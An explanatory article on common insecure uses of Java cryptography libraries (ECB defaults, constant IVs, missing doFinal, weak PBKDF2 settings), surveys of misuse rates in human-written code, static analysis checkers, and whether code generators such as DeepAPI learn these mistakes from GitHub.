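# Do neural code generators trained on public repositories reproduce insecure cryptographic API usage?

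## Java cryptography libraries and the common mistakes in using them

Most programs that encrypt, sign or hash data call a library to do it. Java's standard interface is the Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA), which covers ciphers, hashes, keys and signatures. A call can compile, run and return plausible-looking bytes while breaking a rule that its security depends on. This is called a cryptographic API misuse (an API, or application programming interface, is the set of calls that a library offers to other programs). Several of these misuses come down to one missing word or line. *To Fix or Not to Fix* (Wickert, Baumgärtner and colleagues, 2022) reports at least one misuse in 185 of the 210 applications in its open-source Java sample that used a cryptographic API. Much code of this sort is in public repositories on GitHub, and AI models that write code learn from those repositories.

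A neural code generator is a program that writes code from patterns it has learned in existing code. In an older design, the sequence-to-sequence model, one network (the encoder) turns a request such as "generate random number" into a list of numbers, and a second network (the decoder) emits the matching calls one after another. *GitHub Considered Harmful* (Tony, Díaz Ferreyra and Scandariato, 2022) tested a model of this type, DeepAPI, on cryptographic tasks. DeepAPI was trained on about 7.5 million pairs of call sequence and comment from GitHub. Today's generators are mostly language models. A language model cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and, given the tokens so far, assigns a probability to every possible next token. Training raises the probability of the token that came next in the training text. To write a program, the model repeatedly picks a token and appends it.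 So after the characters `Cipher.getInstance("`, a model with no other training would tend to continue the way its training code does. Developers usually train the model further on instructions and human feedback, which can change that tendency.

### How a Java program encrypts a message

AES, the Advanced Encryption Standard, uses a secret key to turn one 16-byte block into another. Messages are usually longer, so the programmer has to decide more than which cipher to use.

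The program first obtains a key. It then calls `Cipher.getInstance` with a transformation, which is a string of the form algorithm/mode/padding, such as `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding`. The mode is the procedure for applying the cipher to a long message, and the padding fills up the last block. The program then calls `init` with the direction (encrypt or decrypt), the key and, in most modes, an initialization vector (IV). The IV is a new input for each message, so that the same text encrypts differently each time. An IV that only has to be unique is usually called a nonce, a number used once. The program passes a long message to `update` in pieces and finishes with `doFinal`. It can pass a short message directly to `doFinal`.

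Oracle's *Java Cryptography Architecture (JCA) Reference Guide* describes the JCA as a set of calls combined with a provider architecture. Providers are libraries that implement the algorithms behind those calls. Java ships with several, and Bouncy Castle is a popular addition that programmers can use either as a JCA provider or through its own interface.

Here is about the shortest fragment that encrypts a message with AES:

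```java
byte[] raw = "MySecretKey12345".getBytes();
SecretKeySpec key = new SecretKeySpec(raw, "AES");
Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key);
byte[] ciphertext = cipher.doFinal(message);
```

The code's output looks like noise, and the matching decryption code recovers the message. But the key is hard-coded, so anyone who can read the source or unpack the shipped program has it. The transformation also names only the algorithm, so Java's standard provider uses electronic codebook (ECB) mode.

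ECB encrypts each block independently, using a one-to-one mapping fixed by the key. Two ciphertext blocks under the same key are therefore equal exactly when their message blocks are equal, even if they come from different messages. In a payroll file made of 16-byte records, for example, two employees whose records both read `SALARY=000050000` get identical ciphertext. Someone without the key can count how many people earn the same amount, notice when a salary changes and, knowing one employee's salary, identify everyone else who earns it.

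Production software has shipped with this flaw. JGroups, a Java messaging library, encrypted network traffic in ECB because its encryption component defaulted to "AES" (bug report *Support for encryption ciphers that require an initialization vector*). Wickert and colleagues note that Zoom's video conferencing system used ECB until May 2020.

The secure counterpart looks like this:

```java
KeyGenerator generator = KeyGenerator.getInstance("AES");
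generator.init(256);
SecretKey key = generator.generateKey();

byte[] nonce = new byte[12];
new SecureRandom().nextBytes(nonce);

Cipher cipher = Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding");
cipher.init(Cipher.ENCRYPT_MODE, key, new GCMParameterSpec(128, nonce));
byte[] ciphertext = cipher.doFinal(message);
```

GCM (Galois/Counter Mode) encrypts the nonce and a running counter rather than the message itself, then combines the result with the message by XOR (bitwise addition without carrying): Cᵢ = Pᵢ ⊕ E(nonce, counterᵢ). Because the counter changes with each block, equal message blocks produce different ciphertext. GCM also computes an authentication tag, here 128 bits long, that lets the receiver detect any change to the ciphertext. The nonce is sent with the ciphertext and does not need to be secret. The key does, but the fragment does not show where the program stores it afterwards. Key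 storage is often the harder problem, which is probably one reason people paste keys into source code.

### What happens when the mode or the IV is missing

The meaning of a bare `"AES"` depends on the provider. Secondary papers are unreliable on this, and the providers' documentation and source code are better sources.

Oracle's *JDK Providers Documentation* lists ECB mode and PKCS5Padding as the defaults for many symmetric ciphers in SunJCE, the provider behind Java's ordinary ciphers. Although ECB remains the default, Oracle warns on the same page that using it to encrypt several blocks could lead to "trivial and full disclosure of confidential data", and recommends that programmers always specify the algorithm, mode and padding.

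The Bouncy Castle provider also uses ECB for a plain `AES`, at least in version 1.61, where the table that maps algorithm names to classes links `AES` to the ECB class. Tony and colleagues write instead that adding the Bouncy Castle provider replaces ECB with CBC (cipher block chaining), a more secure mode. They therefore counted a bare `"AES"` as a misuse only where the code named no provider. If the GitHub projects in their sample used a release that behaves like 1.61, some of the code they counted as correct encrypts in ECB, and their count of misuses is a little low.

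Bouncy Castle's own interface has no transformation string, so it has no default mode. The programmer assembles the cipher from parts, for example by wrapping an `AESEngine` in a `CBCBlockCipher`. A programmer who forgets the wrapper and passes blocks directly to the engine is using ECB. The provider's ECB class is little more than the engine itself.

Omitting the IV can be harmless or harmful. *Class Cipher*, Java's documentation of the cipher class, sets the contract for JCA providers, including the standard one. If a mode needs an IV and the program doesn't supply one, the provider is supposed to generate it when encrypting and throw an exception when decrypting. The program can fetch the generated IV with `getIV` and send it with the ciphertext. Under this contract, leaving the IV out when encrypting is an acceptable way to use CBC or GCM, and much better than using a made-up constant.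 However, the provider may use "default or random values", so a fixed default would satisfy the contract while defeating the purpose of an IV.

Bouncy Castle, when used as a provider, appears to generate random IVs in ordinary use. According to a developer's note in Android's source, its AES/GCM implementation generates 16-byte IVs by itself. Android's own key store accepts only 12-byte IVs in that mode, so a test that passed values from one to the other had to be changed. In *BaseBlockCipher*, Giro (2016) changed Android's copy of Bouncy Castle to assume an IV of zero for certain password-derived keys, instead of creating a random IV or throwing an exception when decrypting. This change makes sense only if Bouncy Castle normally creates a random IV and throws an exception when decrypting.

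Bouncy Castle's handling of password-based ciphers has changed between versions. wolfgangs-px (2025), in *Bouncy Castle 1.80*, reported that encryption without an IV had worked in version 1.79 but failed in 1.80 with the message that the IV must be 16 bytes long. A project collaborator confirmed that earlier versions had generated a backup IV internally and that 1.80 had introduced a length check. Users complained because they had databases full of strings encrypted the old way. According to Plissonneau Duquène, in *Backport the fix for EncryptionOperationNotPossibleException*, the 1.81 beta restored the old behaviour and derives the missing IV from the password and the salt, a value mixed into the password. A program that always uses the same password and salt therefore always gets the same IV, although no line of its code shows this.

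Omitting the IV is dangerous in Bouncy Castle's own interface. The entry for `init` in Bouncy Castle's *Class CBCBlockCipher* states that if the parameters don't include an IV, "the IV will be all zeros", so the cipher neither throws an exception nor generates a random value. A Java programmer who is used to the JCA generating the IV and then switches to Bouncy Castle's interface gets a constant IV without having written one in the code.

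### Skipping the last call

Finalisation is the last call in a cryptographic operation. For a cipher, this call is `doFinal`, and the effect of skipping it depends on the mode.

In CBC mode, omitting the call to `doFinal` can lose the end of the message. The cipher processes whole blocks, so a 40-byte message fills two 16-byte blocks and leaves 8 bytes in a buffer. *Class Cipher* specifies that `doFinal` processes the remaining bytes and applies the padding, so without the call they never reach the output. Bouncy Castle's own interface can hold back more. Its *Class BufferedBlockCipher* states that the wrapper releases a block only when its buffer is full and more data arrives, or when the program calls `doFinal`. A message of exactly 16 bytes therefore produces no output until that call. The omission damages data more than it leaks it, and a programmer who tests encryption and decryption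 together will usually notice.

In GCM, a program that omits `doFinal` also loses protection against tampering. During encryption, `doFinal` appends the authentication tag. During decryption, it recomputes the tag and throws an `AEADBadTagException` if the result differs from the tag received. Without the call, an encrypting program sends ciphertext that nobody can authenticate. A decrypting program never checks the tag, and if its provider returns plaintext during `update`, the program may use data that an attacker has altered. Tests that use only unaltered data can miss the fault.

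Wickert and colleagues ranked misuses by severity and put unfinished cryptographic operations in their highest class. This ranking seems right when the receiver never checks an authentication tag, but harsh when a CBC message is truncated.

### Wrong values in correct calls

A missing `doFinal` is a call-sequence misuse, meaning that a required call is absent, wrong or out of order. Passing the bare `"AES"` is a parametric misuse, the other large family, in which the program makes the right call but passes it a wrong value. Most of the other common mistakes are also parametric.

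**A constant IV** can weaken encryption even when the transformation is well chosen. CBC XORs each plaintext block with the previous ciphertext block before encrypting it, Cᵢ = E(Pᵢ ⊕ Cᵢ₋₁), and uses the IV as the previous block for the first one. With a constant IV, two messages that begin alike have identical ciphertexts up to the first block in which they differ. The IV must also be unpredictable, because an attacker who can predict it can test guesses about earlier messages. Suppose the attacker suspects that the first block of an old message was G, knows that message's IV, and can get the program to encrypt a chosen text under a predictable new IV′. The attacker submits G ⊕ IV ⊕ IV′. The program XORs this with IV′, which cancels, and outputs E(G ⊕ IV). If that equals the old message's first ciphertext block, the guess was right.

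A GCM nonce can be predictable, even a simple counter, but it must not repeat under the same key. If two messages share a key and nonce, they are encrypted with the same mask, so the XOR of the ciphertexts equals the XOR of the plaintexts. The repetition can also let an attacker forge messages. The JDK 21 text of *Class Cipher* told callers to re-initialise with a different IV (the nonce) after each GCM encryption. A newer edition of *Class Cipher* says that ciphers of this type may reject further operations after `doFinal` until the program calls `init` again. This catches accidental reuse of the same object, but not a program that creates a new object each time and passes in the same twelve-byte nonce.

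One common mistake is choosing a weak algorithm. DES, a cipher from the 1970s, has a key so short that an attacker can try every possibility, and researchers have produced collisions (two inputs with the same hash) for MD5 and SHA-1. Java still supplies old algorithms for compatibility. Oracle lists MD2, MD5 and SHA-1 among the hashes in its standard providers, so a program can use MD5 without causing an error.

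One common mistake is choosing an RSA key that is too short. RSA, the public-key system behind many signatures and certificates, can be broken by factoring a large number, and the key length is that number's length in bits. Oracle's provider creates 3072-bit keys by default but accepts requests for keys as short as 512 bits. The US standards agency NIST no longer approves 1024-bit keys for making new signatures, and in February 2020 Fabrice Boudot and colleagues factored RSA-250, an 829-bit challenge number. A Java program can therefore still generate an RSA key shorter than a number that has been publicly factored. Both editions of *Class Cipher* still list 1024 bits among the RSA key sizes that every Java platform must support, a compatibility requirement that a hurried reader could mistake for advice.

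**A fixed salt and too few iterations.** Programs often have to turn a password into a key. The usual method in Java is PBKDF2, a function that hashes the password together with a salt and then repeats the hashing many times:

```java
PBEKeySpec spec = new PBEKeySpec(password, salt, iterations, 256);
```

With an iteration count of c, an attacker needs about N × c hash operations to test a list of N likely passwords, so raising the count from 1,000 to 100,000 requires a hundred times as many operations. If each of m users has a different salt, the attacker must repeat this work for each user, for a total of about m × N × c operations. If the programmer hard-codes one salt for everyone, the attacker can hash the list once for all users, and can do so in advance. Wickert and colleagues rate a static salt as medium severity and a low iteration count as low severity.

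`PBEKeySpec` keeps an internal copy of the password, which the program should erase by calling `clearPassword` after deriving the key. Programmers probably forget this call because the encryption works the same without it. If they omit it, someone who can read the program's memory can find the password there. Storing a password as a Java string creates the same risk, because a program cannot overwrite a string and must wait for Java's garbage collector (the mechanism that frees unused memory) to remove it. Both mistakes are low in severity because an attacker must already have broken into the machine to exploit them.

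When a tool reports "one misuse", it may therefore have found either a key that anyone can read in the source or a password that stays in memory a few seconds too long.

### How a checker decides that code is a misuse

Researchers use static analysis, which examines code without running it, to count misuses in thousands of programs. Two opposite approaches dominate the work on Java.

Cryptography experts use the language CrySL to specify how to use a class correctly. A CrySL rule lists the permitted calls, their required order, the limits on their parameters, and the conditions that objects passed to them must already meet. The rule for `PBEKeySpec` requires a program to create the object with enough iterations and a salt from a proper random source, then call `clearPassword`. The tool CogniCrypt_SAST checks programs against such rules and reports every deviation, an approach Wickert and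 colleagues call allowlisting. CryptoGuard uses denylisting: it searches Java code for known vulnerabilities that its developers have described, such as a constant key or ECB mode.

CrySL rules also link objects together. A rule for a key can guarantee that the key is sound, and the rule for `Signature` can require that guarantee. Wickert and colleagues illustrate this with a short method that signs some data. It requests SHA-1 with RSA, gets its key from a helper function that returns one of insecure length, and never calls `sign`. The checker reports a bad parameter, a missing guarantee and an incomplete operation. It reports the missing guarantee at a line that looks correct on its own. One bad key can lead to reports everywhere the program uses it, so the total number of reports is a poor measure of how many mistakes a programmer made. The misuse rate, the share of examined programs with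 at least one detected misuse, is less affected by this, but it counts a program with one uncleared password the same as a program that gets everything wrong.

An allowlist like CrySL's tends to flag sound code, because an unusual way of using a class, or an algorithm newer than the rules, counts as a misuse until somebody updates the rule. A denylist like CryptoGuard's tends to miss mistakes that its developers did not think of. Wickert and colleagues mark the unfinished operation and the uncleared password as threats that CryptoGuard's developers had not discussed, so a program whose only fault is a missing `doFinal` can fail the CrySL check and pass CryptoGuard's.

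Two rule sets that cover the same mistake may set different thresholds for it. The CrySL-based model of Wickert and colleagues requires at least 10,000 iterations for PBKDF2, so a program with 5,000 counts as a misuse. That program would pass if the minimum were 1,000, and many programs that pass now would fail if it were 100,000. The right minimum rises as attackers' hardware gets faster, so a study from 2022 and one from 2026 may justifiably classify identical code differently.

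CBC with PKCS5 padding is a less obvious case. Tony and colleagues treat it as secure if the sender adds a separate authentication code and the receiver checks it before decrypting. Wickert and colleagues list the combination as a medium-severity weakness, because a server that reveals whether a submitted message's padding was valid can help an attacker decrypt the message piece by piece. They add that the attack needs a program that responds to the attacker, so it does not work against a file on a disk. Whether `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding` counts as a misuse therefore depends on code that may be in another file or on another machine. Java's documentation also uses it as the example transformation, so people and models that learn from examples will have seen it often.

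The tools also cannot account for a call's purpose. MD5 is a bad choice for protecting a signature but acceptable for detecting changes to a cached file, and the call is the same in both programs. Wickert and colleagues call a report an "effective false positive" when it is correct by the rules but no developer would act on it.

Differences between rule sets make it harder to compare models with people. If one study finds misuses in 60% of generated programs and another, using a different rule set, finds them in 90% of human-written programs, the rules may account for the entire difference.

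### Three meanings of "reproduce"

To say that code models reproduce insecure usage can mean three things, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is that generated code contains the same misuses. A handful of generated programs that use ECB, constant IVs or another of these misuses is enough to establish it.

A stronger claim is that these mistakes turn up at similar rates in model and human code. Testing it requires comparing the two on the same tasks, with the same rules and the same denominator. The denominator is easy to get wrong. If a model often writes programs that do not compile, its measured rate of mistakes will depend on whether the researcher counts those programs, whereas most human code in a repository has already been compiled.

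Finding the same mistakes in public repositories and in a model's output does not prove that the training data caused them, although that is the natural explanation, since a language model learns to continue code the way its training code continued. `Cipher.getInstance("AES")` is the shortest call that works, and Java's documentation lists the algorithm-only form as valid. A model trained on the manual and no GitHub code might well write it, as beginners do. The prompt may also ask for a brief example, which makes default settings more likely. To separate these explanations, a researcher has to change the training data, keep everything else the same and see whether the misuses change.

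Either the second or the third claim can also be true without the other. A model might learn insecure patterns from GitHub and then lose most of them in later training, so the data would be a cause but the rates would still differ. Or people and models might make the same mistake equally often because the same badly chosen default leads to it in both cases.

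## How often human-written code misuses cryptographic libraries

Surveys of human-written programs that use cryptography have found at least one misuse in between half and nearly all of them. Much of that range comes from differences in what the researchers counted and which rules they applied.

### Surveys of apps and repositories

The first large survey covered Android apps, which typically use the JCA. For *An Empirical Study of Cryptographic Misuse in Android Applications*, Egele, Brumley and colleagues (2013) downloaded 145,095 apps from Google's app store in mid-2012. They excluded apps that used no cryptography, or used it only through eleven common libraries, which left 15,134. Their tool, CryptoLint, traces a value in a cryptographic call back to its origin, so it can distinguish a key written into the code from a randomly generated one. It finished analyzing 11,748 apps, of which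 10,327 (88%) broke at least one of six rules. The most common faults were ECB mode (7,656 apps), constant keys (3,644) and constant IVs (1,932). The rules did not cover hash functions.

Krüger (2020), in *CogniCrypt*, ran the CrySL-based checker on 10,000 Android apps updated in 2017. With common libraries excluded, 4,349 apps used the JCA, and 95% of those had at least one misuse. Krüger's rules cover 23 classes, including the one for hashing, so this result doesn't mean that developers had become worse since 2012. An approximation of CryptoLint's six rules produced 5,507 reports on the same apps, compared with 20,426 under Krüger's rules.

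Krüger also checked the latest version of every package on Maven Central, the main public store of compiled Java libraries. The thesis gives a misuse rate of 63% among packages that use the JCA, although its own counts, 4,929 flagged packages out of 7,287, give 68%. Call-sequence misuses made up 39% of the reports for Maven Central, compared with 23% for the Android apps. Most were unfinished operations, such as a cipher with no call to `doFinal`. Some of these may be false alarms, because a library can leave the last call to the program that uses it.

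GitHub projects are closer to what code models are trained on. Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Developer Experience in Using Java Cryptography*, ran the same checker on 2,324 Java projects that used the JCA and found misuses in 1,682 of them (72%). Hazhirpasand, Ghafari and Nierstrasz (2020), in *Java Cryptography Uses in the Wild*, found misuses in 487 of 489 projects (nearly 100%). Both studies used the same tool on the same kind of code, but the samples differed and the tool's rules may have changed in between. The 88% that Wickert and colleagues measured lies between the two results.

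Rahaman, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *CRYPTOGUARD*, applied their denylist tool to 46 popular Apache Software Foundation projects, including Hadoop and Spark. It flagged 39 (85%). They read all 1,295 alerts by hand and confirmed 1,277, a precision of 98.6%. This precision shows that the flagged code matched the tool's rules, but not that somebody could attack it. Of the confirmed alerts, 222 (17%) are for plain HTTP addresses and involve no cryptographic call.

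Misuse was less common in Python code. *Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* (2021) covers 895 popular apps from GitHub and reports misuses in 52% of those that used a cryptographic library. Only 7% of the 1,501 misuses were in the apps' own code.

Libraries matter even more on Android, where each app ships with copies of the libraries it uses. Muslukhov, Boshmaf and Beznosov (2018), in *Source Attribution of Cryptographic API Misuse in Android Applications*, found that libraries were the only source of misuse in 89.5% of the apps they flagged from 2016. One library accounted for 50,015 apps, or 56% of those flagged. That library's mistake counts 50,015 times in a survey of apps but might appear only once in a model's training data, or never if the library's source is private. Android figures are therefore a poor guide to how often misuse appears in training data.

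The mix of mistakes has also changed over time. Muslukhov and colleagues found that between 2012 and 2016, the share of relevant calls that used ECB fell from 53% to 29%, but the share of CBC calls with a constant IV rose from 31% to 71%, mainly because of libraries. They suggest that a new warning about ECB in Android's programming environment may have helped reduce its use. They also found many bad suggestions online for suppressing the warning.

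### Counting programs and counting uses

Most of the headline figures give the share of programs with at least one misuse. A larger program has more chances to fail this test. Suppose that each use of a cryptographic library is a misuse with probability p, independently of the others. A program with n uses then has at least one misuse with probability

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each use of a cryptographic library independently has a 28% chance of being wrong (p = 0.28), the chance that a program contains at least one misuse is 73% with four uses and 93% with eight, even though the programmer is no more careless.

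Three of the surveys allow a comparison of the two units on the same code:

| Survey | Programs with at least one misuse | Uses that are misuses |
|---|---|---|
| Muslukhov and colleagues, Android apps from 2016 | 92% | about 28% |
| Krüger, Android apps updated in 2017 | 95% | 51% |
| Hazhirpasand and colleagues (2019), GitHub projects | 72% | 64% |

The gap is large in the Android surveys and small on GitHub. The GitHub projects averaged 3.9 uses, of which 2.5 were misuses, so the formula predicts that about 98% of projects would contain a misuse. Only 72% did, because neither of the formula's assumptions holds in real projects. Uses are unevenly spread (the standard deviation was 7.4), so many projects have only one or two. Mistakes also cluster, since a developer who gets one call wrong often repeats the error nearby. In an extreme case, the share of projects affected can even be lower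 than the share of uses that are wrong. For example, if nine projects have one correct use each and a tenth has 91 misuses, 91% of uses are misuses but only 10% of projects are affected.

The misuse rate of generated programs is best compared with that of human-written code of the same size. A generated program usually performs one task in a few lines, whereas the Android apps, 95% of which contained a misuse, had about nine cryptographic objects each. A 60% misuse rate among generated programs would therefore not show that the model is safer than the Android developers. The share of individual uses that are wrong isn't quite the right comparison either, because even a short encryption routine involves a key, an IV and a cipher, and can misuse any of them.

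In *Stack Overflow Considered Helpful! Deep Learning Security Nudges Towards Stronger Cryptography*, Fischer, Xiao and colleagues (2019) collected 10,558 Java code examples from Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. The examples dealt with ciphers, keys, IVs, hashes or encrypted connections. The researchers split them into methods (named blocks of code, usually a few lines long) and classified each method with a neural network trained on labels from two security experts. Of the distinct methods, 6,442 (64%) were insecure and 3,579 were secure. The labels were strict and treated MD5 as insecure whatever its purpose. An earlier study, which they summarise, put the share of insecure cryptographic examples on the site at 30%. The human baseline for short pieces of code can therefore double depending on the sample and the labelling rules.

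### Why developers make these mistakes

Bad defaults explain much of the ECB problem. Of the 7,656 apps in which Egele and colleagues found ECB, 5,656 got it by default because they did not name a mode. `AES` with no mode specified was the second most common transformation in the sample, with 4,803 occurrences, behind `AES/CBC/PKCS5Padding` with 5,878.

The documentation gave developers little help. Egele and colleagues noted that the page for `Cipher` did not mention the ECB default, and that, of the classes they studied, only `SecureRandom` had a useful discussion of security. Hazhirpasand and colleagues pointed out in 2020 that Java's documentation for `PBEKeySpec` gives no minimum for the iteration count it requires. When they reported misuses to project maintainers, several quoted the documentation in reply, including one who wrote that "MD5 is still supported by java according to the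 Java documentation."

Developers with more practice don't seem to write more secure cryptographic code. In their 2019 survey, Hazhirpasand and colleagues compared developers by how much cryptographic code they had written and how many different classes they had used. After discounting developers with only a few contributions, the survey found that neither measure was associated with a higher share of secure code. About 42% of the developers had made a mistake in every contribution, and 27% had made no mistakes.

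Egele and colleagues followed the code of one open-source password manager through two years of changes. The first versions used AES in ECB mode. The developer then switched to CBC but hard-coded the IV. Later versions generated a new IV each time, but with Java's ordinary random number generator, whose output an attacker may be able to predict. Each change fixed the previous mistake but left or introduced another, so a survey that records only whether a program has a misuse would show no progress.

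Rahaman and colleagues found a function in Apache Ranger, a tool for controlling access to data, that used the MD5 hash of the password as the salt and set the iteration count to the password's length plus one. An eight-character password therefore got nine iterations. The iterations added little protection, because an attacker who had the salt could test each guess with a single MD5 hash.

*Python Crypto Misuses in the Wild* compares its results with earlier surveys of Android apps and C programs, and concludes that libraries that leave fewer decisions to developers help them avoid misuses. The surveys covered different programs and applied different rules, so the comparison is suggestive at best, but it fits the ECB figures.

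### Secure examples on Stack Overflow

Developers also copy insecure code from Stack Overflow. Fischer and colleagues review earlier research that found severely vulnerable code from the site in more than 190,000 Android apps. Another group checked a sample of posts by hand and found that those with insecure code had more views and higher scores on average than those with secure code, so votes gave developers little protection.

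Fischer and colleagues report that 99.37% of the insecure examples (6,402 of 6,442 methods) had a similar secure alternative on the site. They counted a secure method as similar if it performed exactly the same list of tasks, such as setting up a cipher or creating an IV, even if the code itself was different. When they also required a similarity score above 0.81, where 1 would mean a perfect match in the network's representation of the code, the share fell to 93.86%. Above 0.9, it was about three quarters. "Secure" here means that the network detected no insecure pattern, and it sometimes made mistakes.

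The group then tested whether warnings and recommendations on the site would change what people copied. Twenty-seven participants, mostly students, solved programming tasks with the help of Stack Overflow, and 16 of them saw the warnings. When creating a key, 84.6% of the solutions from the warned group were secure, compared with 40% from the others. The groups were small, but the result suggests that many people choose insecure code because they cannot tell it from secure code.

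Several participants also produced insecure code from secure examples. They combined the line that creates an IV from one recommended example with an empty array that had served a different purpose in another, which produced an all-zero IV. A language model also assembles programs from patterns in different places in its training data, so it could make the same mistake even if every example it learned from was secure.

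If the 99.37% figure means that public code contains both secure and insecure solutions to nearly every common task, a model trained on that code has examples of both to learn from.

### Flagged misuses that do no harm

Many of the flagged misuses are not vulnerabilities. Wickert and colleagues examined 157 findings from their Java projects by hand. They classed 93 as true positives and 35 as false positives, and the false positives included correct reports that no developer would act on. (These add up to 128, slightly more than the 126 findings they say they could judge.) A little over a quarter of the findings they judged were therefore of no practical use. However, they rated nearly half of all the misuses in their study as highly severe.

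Hashing is the main source of misuse reports that turn out to be harmless. Of the 185 projects that Wickert and colleagues flagged, 113 misused Java's hashing class, `MessageDigest`, while only about one in five misused `Cipher`. Hazhirpasand and colleagues contacted the maintainers of 216 projects in 2020, and those of 140 replied. Maintainers of 46 projects objected that the flagged code had nothing to do with security, and only seven projects' maintainers agreed to fix it. Some projects used MD5 to turn an email address into the address of a profile picture. Another used SHA-1 because the WebSocket standard requires it.

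The most widespread misuse in the Android survey by Muslukhov and colleagues was harmless. The survey flagged 50,015 apps because they included Google's Play library, which used a constant key and a constant IV to decrypt parts of its own code. Google had encrypted that code to make it harder to read, and the key had to ship with it.

Maintainers can be wrong about their own code, and some attacks become obvious only when somebody tries them. Help Net Security's *Popular Android apps are rife with cryptographic vulnerabilities* reports that reverse-engineering 28 of the apps tested with Crylogger, a tool that looks for misuses while an app is running, showed 14 to be open to attack. For some of those attacks, the attacker would first need extra privileges on the phone.

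These corrections could lower the human baseline a great deal. If 27% of reports are harmless, the share of uses on GitHub that were misuses would fall from 64% to about 47%. This is a rough estimate, because it applies a rate from one sample to another. The harmless reports are concentrated in hashing, so removing them would probably clear more programs than if they were scattered at random. Krüger found a wrong parameter value in 91% of the Android apps that used the JCA, but in only 20% when hashing was left out. The second figure is too low as a measure of real danger, since some programs do use MD5 to protect passwords or signatures.

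Removing harmless reports may lower the human misuse rate more than a model's. Researchers usually ask models for code with an evident security purpose, such as encrypting a message or storing a password, and misuse in such code is hard to dismiss as harmless. A comparison that seems to show equal rates, such as the one between GPT-4 and GitHub, could therefore hide a higher rate of harmful misuse in the model's code.

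Harmless code can also become harmful when it is reused for another purpose. A developer or a model that has seen many harmless uses of MD5 may write the same call to protect a password. It therefore makes sense to include harmless misuses when studying what a model learns, even though they should not be held against the people who wrote them.

### Filtering insecure code out of training data

Developers of code models could try to remove misuses before training. None of these surveys examined how often developers do this, and companies seldom publish the training sets of their leading models. The surveys do give some idea of which filters would work.

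Selecting popular code would probably not help much, given the Apache results and the scores on Stack Overflow. Keeping only code that compiles and passes its tests would probably not help much either, since code with a misuse usually does both. A privacy filter that blanks out passwords and keys would remove the secret but could leave the surrounding line, and a model can still learn from that line to put a key in the source.

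Static analysis is more promising but hard to apply to everything on GitHub. Hazhirpasand and colleagues downloaded 2,780 projects for their 2019 survey and could compile 2,360 of them. About 15% of the analyses then exceeded the 15-minute limit. A filter based on static analysis would have to either discard or keep all the code it could not check. It would also remove harmless uses of MD5 along with dangerous ones.

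The neural network that Fischer and colleagues built classifies code fragments, so it does not need complete programs. It separated secure from insecure patterns with an average score of 0.992, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Their search for secure alternatives also suggests that filtering training data with such a classifier would leave a model with secure examples of almost every common task. The model could still combine two of those examples into code that uses an initialization vector of zeros.

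## DeepAPI: a sequence-to-sequence model trained on GitHub call sequences

In December 2022, Tony and colleagues published one of the first studies of what a code generator learns from the cryptographic code on GitHub. They found at least one misuse in 59.7% of the human-written call sequences they checked. They then gave DeepAPI the same tasks, but its output was so far from working code that they never counted the misuses in it. Their results are therefore more informative about the training data than about the model.

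Although GitHub Copilot was already available and could write whole programs, DeepAPI is easier to study because its developers published a detailed account of how they built its training data.

### How DeepAPI turns a sentence into calls

*Deep API Learning* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) treats the task as translating English into sequences of Java calls. Given "read text file", for example, DeepAPI should produce `FileReader.new` and then `BufferedReader.new`, where `.new` stands for creating an object.

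The encoder reads the request one word at a time. After each word x it updates a list of 1,000 numbers, the hidden state h:

hₜ = f(hₜ₋₁, xₜ)

The decoder then picks calls one by one. For each position it estimates the probability of every call in its vocabulary, given the calls so far and a summary c of the request:

p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁, c)

DeepAPI computes a new summary of the query for each call it generates by weighting the encoder's states differently, a technique known as attention. For the query "save file in default encoding", the word "file" can count for more than "default" when DeepAPI generates `File.new`. DeepAPI keeps several promising sequences during generation and returns a ranked list.

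For training data, Gu and colleagues downloaded 442,928 Java projects created on GitHub between 2008 and 2014, each with at least one star (a user's mark of approval). For every method with a documentation comment, they paired the comment's first sentence with the calls in the method. This produced 7,519,907 pairs, of which they set aside 10,000 for testing. Training took about 240 hours on one graphics processor.

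The sequences contain the names of calls but not their arguments. `Cipher.getInstance("AES/GCM/NoPadding")` and `Cipher.getInstance("DES")` both become `Cipher.getInstance`, so DeepAPI can't reproduce a weak transformation or a low iteration count. It can reproduce call-sequence misuses, and parametric misuses that are visible in the call names.

Gu and colleagues also took each sequence from a single method. A correct program that initialises a cipher in one method and calls `doFinal` in another therefore contributes two incomplete sequences. They saw this effect with XML, where DeepAPI left out the call that creates the parser, and they suggested that programs often make that call in a different method. A model trained this way could learn to leave out `doFinal` even if the training code is correct.

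DeepAPI's ranking can exaggerate the most common habit in its training data. Suppose that 30% of the training sequences call `clearPassword` after deriving a key. A generator that sampled sequences in proportion to their probabilities would include the call about 30% of the time. DeepAPI puts the most likely sequence first, so its top result would probably omit the call every time. Gu and colleagues gave rarer calls a small advantage to keep very common ones such as `Logger.log` from dominating the results, but at their best setting a call a thousand times rarer than another gains only about 27% in effective probability. A generator's misuse rate can therefore be much higher than the rate in its training data, or much lower if most programmers use the call correctly.

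Two of the 30 requests in DeepAPI's human evaluation were related to cryptography. For "generate md5 hash code", DeepAPI's first result was the correct series of calls to `MessageDigest`. For "generate random number", it was `Random.new` followed by `Random.nextInt`, whose output is fine for a game but too predictable for a cryptographic key. Two developers judged whether the calls fulfilled each request, and they accepted both results. Neither request mentioned security.

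### The call sequences from GitHub

Tony and colleagues compiled 213 cryptographic API call sequences by hand from 42 projects. They searched GitHub for Java code that mentioned `javax.crypto`, `java.security` or `org.bouncycastle`, and kept projects that performed a security task and had readable documentation comments. They followed calls across methods, so their sequences cover whole tasks, whereas DeepAPI's stop at the end of a method.

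They then compared each sequence with the CrySL rules, rules from earlier research and MUBench, a collection of correct and incorrect uses of Java libraries. Seven sequences used classes that none of these sources covered. They found that 83 of the other 206 needed no change, and they wrote corrected versions of the 123 (59.7%) that broke a rule.

This figure is a share of call sequences, each written for a single task, so it is a better comparison for short generated programs than the share of whole projects that contain a misuse. It is also close to the 64% of individual uses that Hazhirpasand and colleagues classed as misuses in their 2019 survey of GitHub projects.

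The sample is small, however. If the 206 sequences were independent, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 53% to 66%. But they came from only 42 projects, and mistakes cluster within projects, so the true interval is wider. The requirement for readable comments may also have favoured more careful projects. Tony and colleagues deliberately ignored popularity, on the grounds that some large code models had been trained without filtering by stars or downloads.

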